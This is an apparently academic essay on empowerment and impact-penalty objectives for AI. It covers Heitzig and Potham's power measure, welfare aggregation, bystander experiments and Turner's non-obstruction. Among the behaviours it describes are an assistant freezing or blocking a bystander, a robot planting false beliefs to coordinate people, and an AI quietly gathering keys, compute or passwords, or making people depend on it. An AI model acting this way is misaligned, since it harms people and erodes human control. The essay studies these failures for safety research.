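Empowerment counts all the results a person can bring about, even those nobody could want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting attainable goals instead. Their revised theory, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the measure from axioms and then combines it across people and over time.

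A goal in this theory is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The robot considers a wide range of possible goals and forms no belief about which one the person has. For each goal $g$, it estimates how well the person would do if they were pursuing it:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without it} \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C_g(s')\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

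This capability is a discounted probability of attaining the goal. With γ = 0.9, a person with an 80% chance of reaching a goal in exactly three steps, who otherwise never reaches it, has a capability of 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58. The average over next states uses the robot's model of how this person would act, including their mistakes, rather than the best possible plan.

The person's individual power adds up the capabilities for all goals:

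$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. Imagine someone with two buttons, each of which brings about one known result. They can attain two goals with certainty, so their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit for any ζ. Now imagine that each button tosses a coin between two results, and that all four results are different. Whichever of the four the person wants, they can get it with probability 1/2. (There is no discounting in either case.)

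| | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four goals at probability 1/2 | 1 bit | log₂(4 × 1/2) = 1 bit | log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits |

Empowerment and power with ζ = 1 rate the two situations equally. With ζ = 2, losing reliability costs the person a full bit.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms require ζ, the exponent applied to each goal's probability of success, to be above 1. Under one axiom, moving capability from a harder goal to an easier one must raise a person's power. With ζ = 2, two goals at 0.5 each give a sum of 0.5, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.82. A robot would therefore prefer to make one goal nearly certain than to keep two even chances, which leaves a person who has the other goal with only a 0.1 chance of achieving it.

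Their case for ζ = 2 rests on symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among $k$ results has log₂ $k$ bits. If chance alone determines the result, with probability 1/$k$ for each, ζ = 2 gives −log₂ $k$. The symmetry is neat, but it isn't evidence about how people weigh reliability against choice.

### Short menus and second questions

Heitzig and Potham predict how a robot would behave if it tried to increase people's power. They recommend that the robot favor high-scoring actions without fully maximizing the score, because their measure of power will almost certainly miss some aspects of it. They derive the predictions from small mathematical models and leave experiments to a companion paper.

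In one model, the robot decides how many options to offer. The person follows the Boltzmann formula with reliability β, so they pick the option they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$ when there are $k$ of them. Longer menus cover more goals but cause more mistakes. The best length is

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6 options, which give the person 1.09 bits. Twenty options give 0.65 bits, hardly more than the 0.63 bits from two. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could, because empowerment doesn't account for human error.

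In another model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and makes a mistake with probability ε each time they respond. The robot can commit to acting only after the person has given the same answer $k$ times in a row. If an answer doesn't match, the process starts again. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the person's capability for the option they want is

| Answers required | Capability |
|---|---|
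| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Asking again would catch a few more errors, but it would also delay the result and give the person another chance to make a mistake. If the robot never obeyed, the person could not attain either goal.

The theory also predicts when the robot would let people pause or destroy it. It predicts that the robot would make binding promises about its own behavior, since people can plan better around a predictable machine. Less reassuringly, the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate and so achieve more of their goals.

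These behaviors depend on the robot's model of how people act. A robot that assumed people never made mistakes would skip the confirmation. A robot that believed β was 3 when it was really 2 would offer 19 options and credit the person with 2.40 bits instead of the actual 0.69. The robot doesn't have to guess what people want, but it still has to predict what they would do for every goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behavior could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

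### Which goals count, and how often

Under the axioms, a person's power doesn't depend on what their goals are, so getting to a hospital counts as much as getting a particular shade of paint. If a person is certain to achieve any of eight goals, and a robot blocks one but makes two new ones certain, their power rises from 3 bits to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, even if the lost goal was getting to the hospital and the new ones are hobbies.

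One reply is that vital abilities support many others. Someone who is ill or locked in can't do much, so they have less power to achieve a wide range of goals. The theory also counts future power, and Heitzig and Potham expect a robot to withhold the means of self-harm if it thinks the person will probably use them. The theory therefore protects health and freedom reasonably well, but only because they are useful for other things. It does little for a goal that matters intensely to someone but doesn't help them achieve other goals, such as reaching a dying relative in time.

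Weighting the goals would answer the objection more directly. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want and gives likely goals more weight, but this brings back some of the errors the method was meant to avoid. A designer could instead give extra weight to a few needs that nearly everyone has. Heitzig and Potham are wary of lists of fundamental capabilities because such lists are hard to compile, but a short, incomplete list seems better to me than giving access to a hospital the same weight as a hobby.

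How a designer divides up the goals can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a person can cook a meal or paint a wall, and the robot must prevent one of them. If each is a single goal, the penalty for preventing either is 1 bit. If the designer counts painting the wall in each of eight colors as a separate goal, there are nine goals. The penalty is then log₂ 9 − log₂ 8 ≈ 0.17 bits for preventing the meal and 3.17 bits for preventing the painting. Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks have the same problem when a vase can stand in many places.

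Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest a fixed rule that makes every possible state a goal. This would stop a designer from slanting the list directly, but someone would still have to decide how finely to describe the world. A model that records the color of the wall would again favor painting over cooking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximizes power can also exploit the choice of goals.

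### Control that nobody needs

Klyubin and colleagues noticed early on that empowerment rewards control even when it is useless. Eyes add nothing to the empowerment of an animal that lives in total darkness. But if the animal can also produce a flash of light, keeping both abilities gives it higher empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turned this concern into a proof. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can set up the environment by enabling either a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal or the actions that lead to the goals.

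| What the robot enables | Empowerment | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Actions that lead to the goals | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | 4 of 4 |

With the switches, the person can at each of three steps either flip one of seven switches or wait. With the useful actions, they can reach one of four goals at one of three moments or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, and adding switches or steps can strengthen that preference without limit.

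Measuring only relevant results could address this objection, but it requires some idea of what people care about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that an agent wants to control. The switches add nothing to the score if whoever chooses the sensor leaves them out.

Individual power handles the example correctly when the list contains only the four real goals, but not when every state counts as a goal. Within three steps, the person can put the switches into 64 arrangements, worth 6 bits without discounting, while the useful actions lead to only five states, worth 2.3 bits. Making every state a goal is the best available answer to the problem of slanted lists, but it makes the problem of useless control worse. I don't see how a measure can avoid both problems without some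 information about which differences matter to people, although rough information might be enough.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions do. If the robot swaps the labels on two buttons, each button still has a distinct result, so the person's empowerment stays the same. But they will get the wrong result until they discover the swap. Individual power falls if the robot's model predicts that the person will follow the labels, just as it could with the jar in the wrong cupboard.

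Even without useless switches or swapped labels, the measures can produce different rankings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on individual power was only 0.58.

### Raising power or preventing its loss

Most of this research asks a robot to increase people's power, whereas an impact penalty only discourages reducing it. The difference is easy to see in the workshop. Going home is always possible, and the person can finish each of the three projects with probability 1 if the key is on the low hook, 0.75 if it is on the high hook, and 0 otherwise. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the results are

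| Ending | Robot's task reward | Person's power | Score with a penalty of λ per bit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 10 | 0 bits | 10 − 2λ |
| Lock the door with a code only the robot knows | 9.5 | 0 bits | 9.5 − 2λ |
| Hang the key high | 9 | 1.43 bits | 9 − 0.57λ |
| Hang the key low | 8 | 2 bits | 8 |

The robot keeps the key for λ below 0.70, uses the high hook for λ between 0.70 and 1.74, and uses the low hook above that. It doesn't need to estimate which project the person prefers or whether they want to work that day. This is also a disadvantage, since the robot will make the same sacrifice on days when nobody needs the key.

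With a penalty on losses, the robot would stop at the low hook. If it instead earned λ for every bit of the person's power, it would also fetch materials for a fourth project, which would raise that power from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. At λ = 2, it would give up as much as 0.64 of its task reward to fetch them, even if nobody wanted the project.

The flaws in the measures apply to both uses. A robot with a penalty on lost empowerment could replace working controls with the seven useless switches and receive no penalty, because the empowerment score would rise from 3.70 to 9 bits. If it restored the working controls, it would be penalized for a loss of 5.30 bits. A long list of goals has a similar weakness, since the robot can block one goal and make up for it with another.

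A robot that avoids reducing people's power would show only some of the predicted behaviors. It would have a reason not to make a menu too long, but no reason to shorten one that was already too long, and it wouldn't add a confirmation step to a process that had none. Ellis and colleagues' results don't apply to such a robot, because they measure how useful an assistant is, not how well it protects people from losses.

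A penalty for reducing people's power can also discourage a robot from following orders. A person choosing between A and B has 1 bit of power. If they order A and the robot does it irreversibly, they have attained their goal but have 0 bits left. If the baseline is the moment before the order, the robot loses reward for obeying. The baseline would have to be a policy of carrying out orders, so that the robot doesn't count people's own choices as damage.

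Heitzig and Potham briefly consider using power as a limit instead of a target. The robot would help its current user in some other way, but could take an action only if people's long-term power was expected to be at least as high as it would be if their power stayed at its present level forever. They caution that this limit may sometimes be impossible to meet. The limit is closer to the purpose of an impact penalty than their main proposal is, and designers would not have to set λ.

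Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that designers could also monitor people's power without making it part of the robot's objective. Designers would use a deployed system's records to compare how often users reach the goal they are pursuing with how often users would satisfy a goal by chance. A shrinking gap would suggest that people were losing control. This check isn't goal-agnostic, because the records have to show what users were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on the result, because that would give it an incentive to distort the measurement.

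## Dividing protection among several people

With one person in the workshop, the designer only has to weigh that person's ability against the robot's task. With several, the robot may be able to protect one person's ability only by reducing another's, for example when it has a single key and two people come in through different doors. The designer then has to decide how much each person's loss counts. Leaving someone out of the objective gives that person's loss a weight of zero.

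### A weight for each person

The considerate agent described so far has a single caring coefficient, α₂, for everyone but itself. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define another version that keeps people apart. Person $i$ has their own coefficient $\alpha_i$ and their own set of possible value functions, and the bonus for stopping in state $s'$ becomes

$$B(s') = \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

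The inner sum is the return the agent expects for person $i$, averaged over its guesses about that person. The outer sum multiplies each person's expected return by their coefficient and adds the results. A negative coefficient gives the agent a reason to make that person worse off, which the paper notes as a possible misuse.

In the garden experiment, the acting agent, Alice and Bob walk separately from the same corner to the same exit, and each step gives the walker a reward of −1. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she gets a reward of −20 if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and Bob a weight of 1. It walks through the garden when Alice's weight is 0 and around it when her weight is 1. When her weight is 10, the agent builds a fence, for a reward of −50, and the fence also forces Bob to take the longer route.

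Suppose the detour takes 4 extra steps, and Alice loses 20 for each of the two who walk through. The changes in return are then

| What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Walks around | −4 | −20 | 0 | −24 |
| Builds a fence | −54 | 0 | −4 | −58 |

The agent walks around once Alice's weight exceeds 0.2 and builds the fence once it exceeds 2.7. With these numbers, the fence leaves the three of them worse off in total than trampling the flowers would. Craft-World showed the same pattern: a small weight on the second agent got the key returned with almost no loss, and a large one lowered the average return. But in Craft-World the considerate agent bore the loss itself, whereas in the garden Bob bears part of it. He has to walk farther, though he did nothing to deserve it and his own weight hasn't changed.

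### Returns without a common scale

The totals in the table assume that one unit of Alice's return is worth one unit of Bob's. This is true in a gridworld because the experimenters wrote both reward functions, but a designer can't be sure it is true for real people. A weight of 10 on a reward of −20 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a reward of −200, so misjudging the scale of Alice's rewards is equivalent to changing her weight.

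Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, explain why watching people's behavior doesn't show how to compare their rewards. If someone's rewards all double, or all rise by the same amount, the best policy for that person stays the same, so their behavior can't reveal which version is right. But if a designer adds everyone's rewards together, doubling one person's can change which policy has the highest sum. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can compare how much two people gain or lose, because there is no universal scale.

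A common remedy is to rescale each person's return so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. *Policy Aggregation* gives the formula

$$\frac{J_i(\pi) - \min J_i}{\max J_i - \min J_i}$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is person $i$'s expected return under the robot's policy π. Adding up returns on this scale is known as relative utilitarianism. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a strategic reason for it: nobody can outweigh the others by reporting enormous utilities.

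Rescaling gives everyone the same range, which is fair only if everyone has about the same amount at stake. Suppose Ana needs the workshop key for a job worth 8 to her, while Ben wants the radio left on, which is worth 1 to him. If nothing else the robot does affects either of them, the key and the radio both count as 1 after rescaling, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the key if it had time for only one.

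The scale also depends on what the robot can do. If it could wreck Ana's equipment and leave her with −72, her range would grow from 8 to 80. Losing the key would then count as only 0.1, and the robot would see to the radio. A capable robot can severely harm nearly everyone, so its ordinary effects on people could look very small on this scale. A designer could reduce this distortion by basing the range only on ordinary outcomes, but would then have to decide which outcomes are ordinary.

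### Sums, products and the worst-off

A designer who knows everyone's returns on a common scale can still combine them in several reasonable ways. Suppose the robot can leave a set of tools in one of three places, and the three people who share them would get the returns below. Bold marks the place each rule selects.

| Place | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Product | Lowest | Weights of 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
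| Front room | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 81 | 1 | 30 |
| Hallway | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | **168** | 4 | **31** |
| Back room | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** | 30 |

The sum is highest for the front room, although Chloe gets almost nothing there. The product, called Nash welfare, is highest for the hallway, because one small return greatly reduces the product. The worst-off person's return is highest for the back room. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention maximizing this return as a way to make their agent fairer. Unlike their worst-case bonus, this rule first averages over the guesses about each person and then takes the lowest average, so one far-fetched guess about Chloe can't determine the result.

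The last column uses a generalized Gini rule, another option that Alamdari and colleagues propose. The designer fixes a list of weights, and the person with the lowest return gets the largest. Here the lowest return counts three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. Unlike the worst-off rule, this rule depends on everyone's return.

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the isoelastic welfare functions:

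$$W_a = \sum_i \frac{V_i^{\,1-a}}{1-a}$$

Here $V_i$ is person $i$'s return, which must be positive, and $a$ sets how strongly the rule favors people with low returns. At $a=0$ the formula is the sum of the returns. At $a=1$ it becomes the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their product, and as $a$ grows the rule approaches the minimum. With the tools, the robot picks the front room at $a=0$, the hallway at $a=1$ and the back room at $a=5$. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on learning from the feedback of several parties, uses this family to separate the statistical problem of estimating what each party values from the normative problem of choosing how to combine those values. Giving every party equal weight is also a normative choice.

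The missing scale affects some rules more than others. If Chloe's returns were written in a smaller unit, as 5, 20 and 25, the sum would now select the back room and the minimum would select the hallway, though nobody's situation had changed. The product would still select the hallway, because multiplying one person's returns by a constant multiplies every product by that constant. But the product depends on where the scale starts. If the designer added 10 to each of Chloe's original returns, the sum would still select the front room, but the product would switch from the hallway to the front room. Many of the returns in these experiments are negative step counts, so a product makes little sense until someone chooses a zero point.

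Voting avoids both problems because it uses only the order of each person's preferences. Under the Borda count, each person gives no points to their last choice, one to the next and so on. The front room gets 4 points, the hallway 3 and the back room 2, whatever units anyone uses. A robot has far too many policies for people to rank one by one, so *Policy Aggregation* measures volume instead of counting policies. It describes each policy by how often the robot would take each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a many-sided shape, and a policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less.

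Alamdari and colleagues show that some of these voting rules are computationally hard, though they can be solved in practice with integer programming. They also adapt rules designed to protect minorities. One lets any group block a share of the policies in proportion to its size. Another, quantile fairness, is meant to give every person a policy they prefer to a large share of the alternatives. It did especially well on fairness in their experiments.

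Ranks discard the size of a loss. The Borda count would select the front room even if Chloe's return there were −1,000. An impact penalty exists mainly to prevent large losses, so a rule based only on ranks is a poor fit unless it also gives people in Chloe's position a veto.

### Power as a common unit

Heitzig and Potham avoid comparing rewards by comparing how likely people are to attain goals. A capability always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards. They combine every person's individual power, $I_h$ (1 bit for a choice between two certain goals), into a single number:

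$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The exponent ξ > 0 sets how much the formula favors people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give $P = -\log_2(1/2 + 1/2) = 0$. If one has 0 bits and the other has 10, $P$ is slightly below 0, so the robot prefers the equal case even though its total is 2 bits rather than 10.

They derive this formula from axioms. Several standard ones, such as treating everyone alike, imply that the robot applies some function $f$ to each person's power and adds up the results. Another axiom requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if a delay makes all goals equally harder to attain. Such a delay lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, which leaves the ranking unchanged only if $f$ is a straight line, a rising exponential, or a curve that levels off toward a ceiling. Finally, moving power from a more powerful person to a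 less powerful one must count as an improvement as long as their order doesn't reverse. This rules out the first two, leaving $f(I) = -2^{-\xi I}$, up to a constant factor.

The result belongs to the isoelastic family. If a person has $I$ bits, the effective number of goals they can attain is $2^I$, and applying the family to that number with $a = 1 + \xi$ gives the same ranking. Heitzig and Potham therefore still face the choice between the sum and the minimum, but they apply it to a different quantity.

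Comparing people also remains a matter of judgment. The axiom of treating everyone alike gives one bit of Ana's power the same weight as one bit of Ben's when they have equal power, but their measured power depends on the designer's list of goals and on the robot's model of how each person acts. At ξ = 1, if the model underestimates Ana's power by 1 bit, the loss of a further bit counts twice as much as it should. This error is safer than the one in reward inference, where a robot gives too little protection to people whose behavior looks erratic.

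The formula also combines people's power at each moment before it combines moments. Suppose Ana has 1 bit of power and Ben has 2, both today and tomorrow. If they swapped places tomorrow, $P$ would be the same on each day, so the formula gives the robot no reason to let them take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first works out each person's power over their lifetime. With ξ = 2, the other exponents at 1 and no discounting, that version ranks taking turns higher. They combine people first mainly for practical reasons, such as having a measure of how much power people have now.

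### Protecting a person's last choice

Under this formula, there are losses to one person that no gain to others can offset. Suppose $k + 1$ people have 1 bit each, and the robot could take away one person's only choice to benefit the other $k$. Before it acts, the sum inside the logarithm is

$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi} + c$$

where $c$ stands for everyone else. A smaller sum means more aggregate power. Afterward, the person with 0 bits contributes $2^0 = 1$. The other $k$ contribute something above zero however much power they gain, so the new sum is greater than $1 + c$. The action therefore lowers aggregate power whenever

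$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi} \le 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

The earlier version by Heitzig and Potham uses ξ = 1, which protects a person's last choice from gains to one other person but not from gains to two. For example, the sum for three people with 1 bit each is 1.5. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other two each rise above 2 bits, the sum falls below 1.5, so a robot that maximizes $P$ would make the trade. Setting ξ = 2 protects the person's last choice from gains to as many as three others, and ξ = 10 protects it from gains to as many as 1,023.

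To keep gains to a million people from outweighing one person's loss, ξ would have to be about 20, and the formula would then behave almost like the worst-off rule. At ξ = 20, if the person with 1 bit lost only a tenth of a bit, no gains to three million people who already had 2 bits each could make up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which holds that everyone should have some choices of their own regardless of what others would gain.

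But the formula doesn't give anyone an unconditional right, because the result depends on how many options the other people start with. If Ana has 1 bit and Ben has none, the sum at ξ = 1 is 1.5. Taking Ana's last choice and giving Ben 2 bits reduces it to 1.25, so the robot would do it. Trades among people with many options are much easier. According to the earlier version, taking one of many options from someone can be offset by giving two new options to a person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many.

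All these trades are possible because the robot gets credit for gains. If the designer instead penalizes each person's losses of power separately, benefiting a million people doesn't reduce the penalty for taking away one person's last choice, and the designer doesn't need a large ξ. Only a high enough task reward can outweigh that penalty. The designer can still protect people with little power by giving their losses larger weights. But penalizing losses separately also discourages fair redistribution. If one person holds all three keys to the workshop, the robot gets a penalty for giving one to somebody else whenever this reduces the holder's power.

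Nobody has tested how the formula for $P$ divides power among people. The earlier version reports a gridworld experiment in which a robot learned, in all five training runs, to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. That world had only one human, so the robot never had to choose between people.

### What happens to people with no weight

Most assistants serve a particular user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues examine how this affects a bystander, a person whom the assistant affects but doesn't serve. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. The assistant can cause this harm without intending to, because its objective leaves the team out.

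They measure the harm with effective empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state a few steps later. For a given assistant policy π, they add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with the usual discounting, and call the expected total $J_B(\pi)$. The loss to the bystander is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. This has the same structure as an impact penalty, with the reference assistant as the baseline, but the researchers calculate it only after training and don't include it in the assistant's reward.

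Their theorem concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, compared with what the reference assistant would do. Suppose the learned assistant takes a discounted total of η more such actions than the reference does, and each one harms the bystander by at least δ. If everything else the assistant does benefits the bystander by at most ε, then $D_B$ is at least ηδ − ε, so the bystander loses whenever ηδ exceeds ε. For example, if the discounted total is ten extra actions and each does 0.3 of harm, the total harm is 3, and benefits of at most 2 elsewhere leave the bystander with a net loss of at least 1. The theorem does little more than add up harms and benefits. It shows that the loss depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, and not only on whether they are available, but it doesn't predict when training will produce an assistant that takes them.

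The experiments test this in 400 randomly generated layouts, each a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk toward their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant's objective is either to maximize the user's empowerment, without any information about goals, or to help the user reach their current goal. The paper calls the second objective goal inference, although according to its appendix the assistant can observe the goal. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

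| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows and a very large one in the last. Greater capability sometimes lowered the rate, which fell from 56% to 31% when an assistant that maximized empowerment could move any box. The researchers suggest that this assistant had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to pick one that hurt the bystander.

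The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged the boxes into a narrow passage and waited in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box trapping them, since the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

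This last case counts as disempowerment largely because the baseline was an assistant that acted at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The assistant that left the box alone would have caused no loss compared with one that did nothing. The percentages therefore include some failures to help, which a penalty with an inaction baseline would not count.

### Why the assistant froze the bystander

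In the last row, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. The assistant that pursued the user's goal did so whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, because they can get in the user's way, and freezes the bystander to remove that noise.

The assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone because its reward was based on estimates of the user's empowerment from simulations in which the bystander moves at random. Holding the real bystander still therefore did little to raise the reward.

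If this explanation is correct, the 27% is only weak evidence for empowerment as an objective, because the restraint came from a simplification in the estimate and not from any weight given to the bystander. An assistant that predicted the bystander's movements accurately might find that the user has more control when the bystander can't move. In that case, a better model of other people would make the assistant more harmful to them, as long as their weight stayed at zero.

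The percentages don't indicate how often real assistants harm bystanders. A 5 × 5 grid has only 25 cells, and three agents share them with boxes and walls, so they are bound to get in each other's way. The program that generated the layouts also searched for starting positions in which boxes could trap the user, so that the assistant would have something to do. The bystander followed a fixed way of planning routes and did not learn to avoid the assistant or object to it. The table counts how often a loss occurred, not how large it was. The experiments do establish that an assistant given an ordinary objective for helping one person can seriously interfere with another, and that the amount of interference varies greatly with the objective even on the same layouts.

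### Giving the bystander a weight

The simplest remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and have the assistant maximize the sum. The researchers tested this in 110 other layouts, in which the agents had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander collected significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

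Equal weights are a strange choice for a personal assistant, since they make it work as hard for a stranger as for its user. The researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize, and that the assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many. A plain sum also doesn't protect anyone's last remaining choice. If the user and the bystander each had 1 bit, the assistant would take the bystander's bit to give the user slightly more than 1 additional bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula would forbid that trade at ξ = 1.

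It would be more natural to reward the assistant for helping its user and penalize it only for leaving a bystander worse off than if it had done nothing. The assistant would not have to free a bystander who was already trapped, but it would have a reason not to stand on a bystander's goal or freeze them. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, so how much it would reduce the assistant's help to its user is unknown. Evidence from a different setting suggests that penalizing only harm still makes agents somewhat less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalized language-model agents for harming an absent party. The share of the agents' favors to each other that did such harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of tasks in which they did favors also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

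## Whether these penalties limit an AI's power over people

Some researchers hope that penalizing an AI for reducing people's ability to achieve their goals could stop a capable system from taking control away from people, as well as prevent minor harms such as a missing key or a blocked doorway. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner asks whether designers can build agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even without fully solving the problem of aligning AI with human interests. The penalty looks promising because it discourages an AI from leaving people less able to get what they want, but it may still allow the AI to gain power over them if they keep that ability only because the AI lets them.

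### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner turned the hope into a precise condition called non-obstruction. It starts from a range of goals that people might have. The AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in the range, people would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it switched off:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } g \text{ in the range}$$

Here $V_g$ is the return people would get if they had goal $g$ and pursued it with the skill they actually have. The condition resembles a penalty on people's losses whose baseline is a world with the AI switched off, except that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss on any of the goals.

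Suppose a person in the workshop might want a chair, a table or a shelf, and building it without help is worth 8 to them. One robot always uses up the wood to build a chair, which is worth 10 to someone who wanted a chair and 0 to anyone else. Another robot sharpens the tools and steps aside, which raises the value of all three projects to 9. Only the second robot is non-obstructive. A robot that asked what the person wanted and then built it well would also be non-obstructive. With either the robot that sharpens the tools or the one that asks, the person's choice still determines the result.

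Non-obstruction is closely related to accepting correction. An AI accepts correction if people can change or stop it, and if it doesn't manipulate them into making the changes it prefers. Turner treats accepting correction as a means to non-obstruction, since switching on an AI with the wrong goal does people little harm if they can soon stop it. But neither property guarantees the other. A robot that uses up the wood within a second is obstructive even if its off-switch works. A robot that hides where nobody can find it, and never affects anyone, is non-obstructive even though nobody can correct it. Turner still expects designers to want AIs that accept correction in practice, because it is hard to know in advance that an AI will be non-obstructive.

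Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user. In the other direction, they prove that if an agent stays non-obstructive under every change to the person's goals and decisions that leaves the person vigilant, it must keep the person vigilant and obey them. Obedience therefore follows from non-obstruction only if the agent would be non-obstructive toward a very wide range of hypothetical people.

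Whether an AI meets the condition also depends on what would happen with it off. If some other system were going to ruin everyone next year, an AI that ruined them first would still meet it. Turner suggests comparing the two cases over only a limited period, such as a month or a year, which handles this example but misses harms that take longer.

### Ability that depends on the AI's help

A person's attainable value depends on how the AI behaves. Suppose the robot replaces the workshop's hand tools with machines that only it can run. With its help, the person can expect a return of 10, up from 8 when they worked alone. Without its help, they can expect only 2, because the hand tools are gone and their skills have faded. A penalty on the person's losses is zero, since 10 is more than 8. Yet the robot, or whoever controls it, can take away most of the person's expected return by refusing to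 help.

Repeating the non-obstruction test later makes this worse. Once the machines are in place, the person's return with the robot off is 2, so the robot passes as long as it leaves them with at least 2. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep using the original 8 as the standard, but estimating what people could have done without the AI gets harder the longer they have lived with it.

The best reply is to make the robot plan for its own failure. Heitzig and Potham suggest, in an appendix, that its model of the world include a chance at every step that it stops working. Suppose the robot could instead install machines that anyone can run, which would give the person 9.5 with its help and 8 without. If it expects to fail with probability $q$, the person's expected returns are

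$$10 - 8q \;\;\text{(machines only it can run)} \qquad 9.5 - 1.5q \;\;\text{(machines anyone can run)}$$

A robot that tries to raise the person's expected return picks the second kind of machine once $q$ exceeds 1/13, or about 7.7%. Heitzig and Potham recommend a failure rate above $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the robot's own discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the failure rate is just over 1% per step, the chance of at least one failure passes 7.7% after about eight steps.

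The designer can set this rate higher than the true one. Like λ, it then reflects the designer's judgment of how much present convenience people should give up for independence. A robot with only a loss penalty needs a further change, because both kinds of machine leave the person's expected return above 8 when $q$ is small. The designer could add a separate penalty for how far the person's return would fall below the original 8 if the robot stopped. That loss would be 6 for the first kind of machine and zero for the second.

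### Power that costs nobody anything yet

Suppose the robot hangs the workshop key on the low hook but first cuts a copy for itself. The person can still expect 8, so a penalty on the person's losses is zero at any λ. But the robot can now come in at night and change the lock. A more capable system could collect money, computing power and passwords in the same way, without making anyone worse off until it used them.

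Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to do something like this by accident. If it does research and tells people the results, it alone may understand some of those results, so its power could grow faster than people's. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is also growing.

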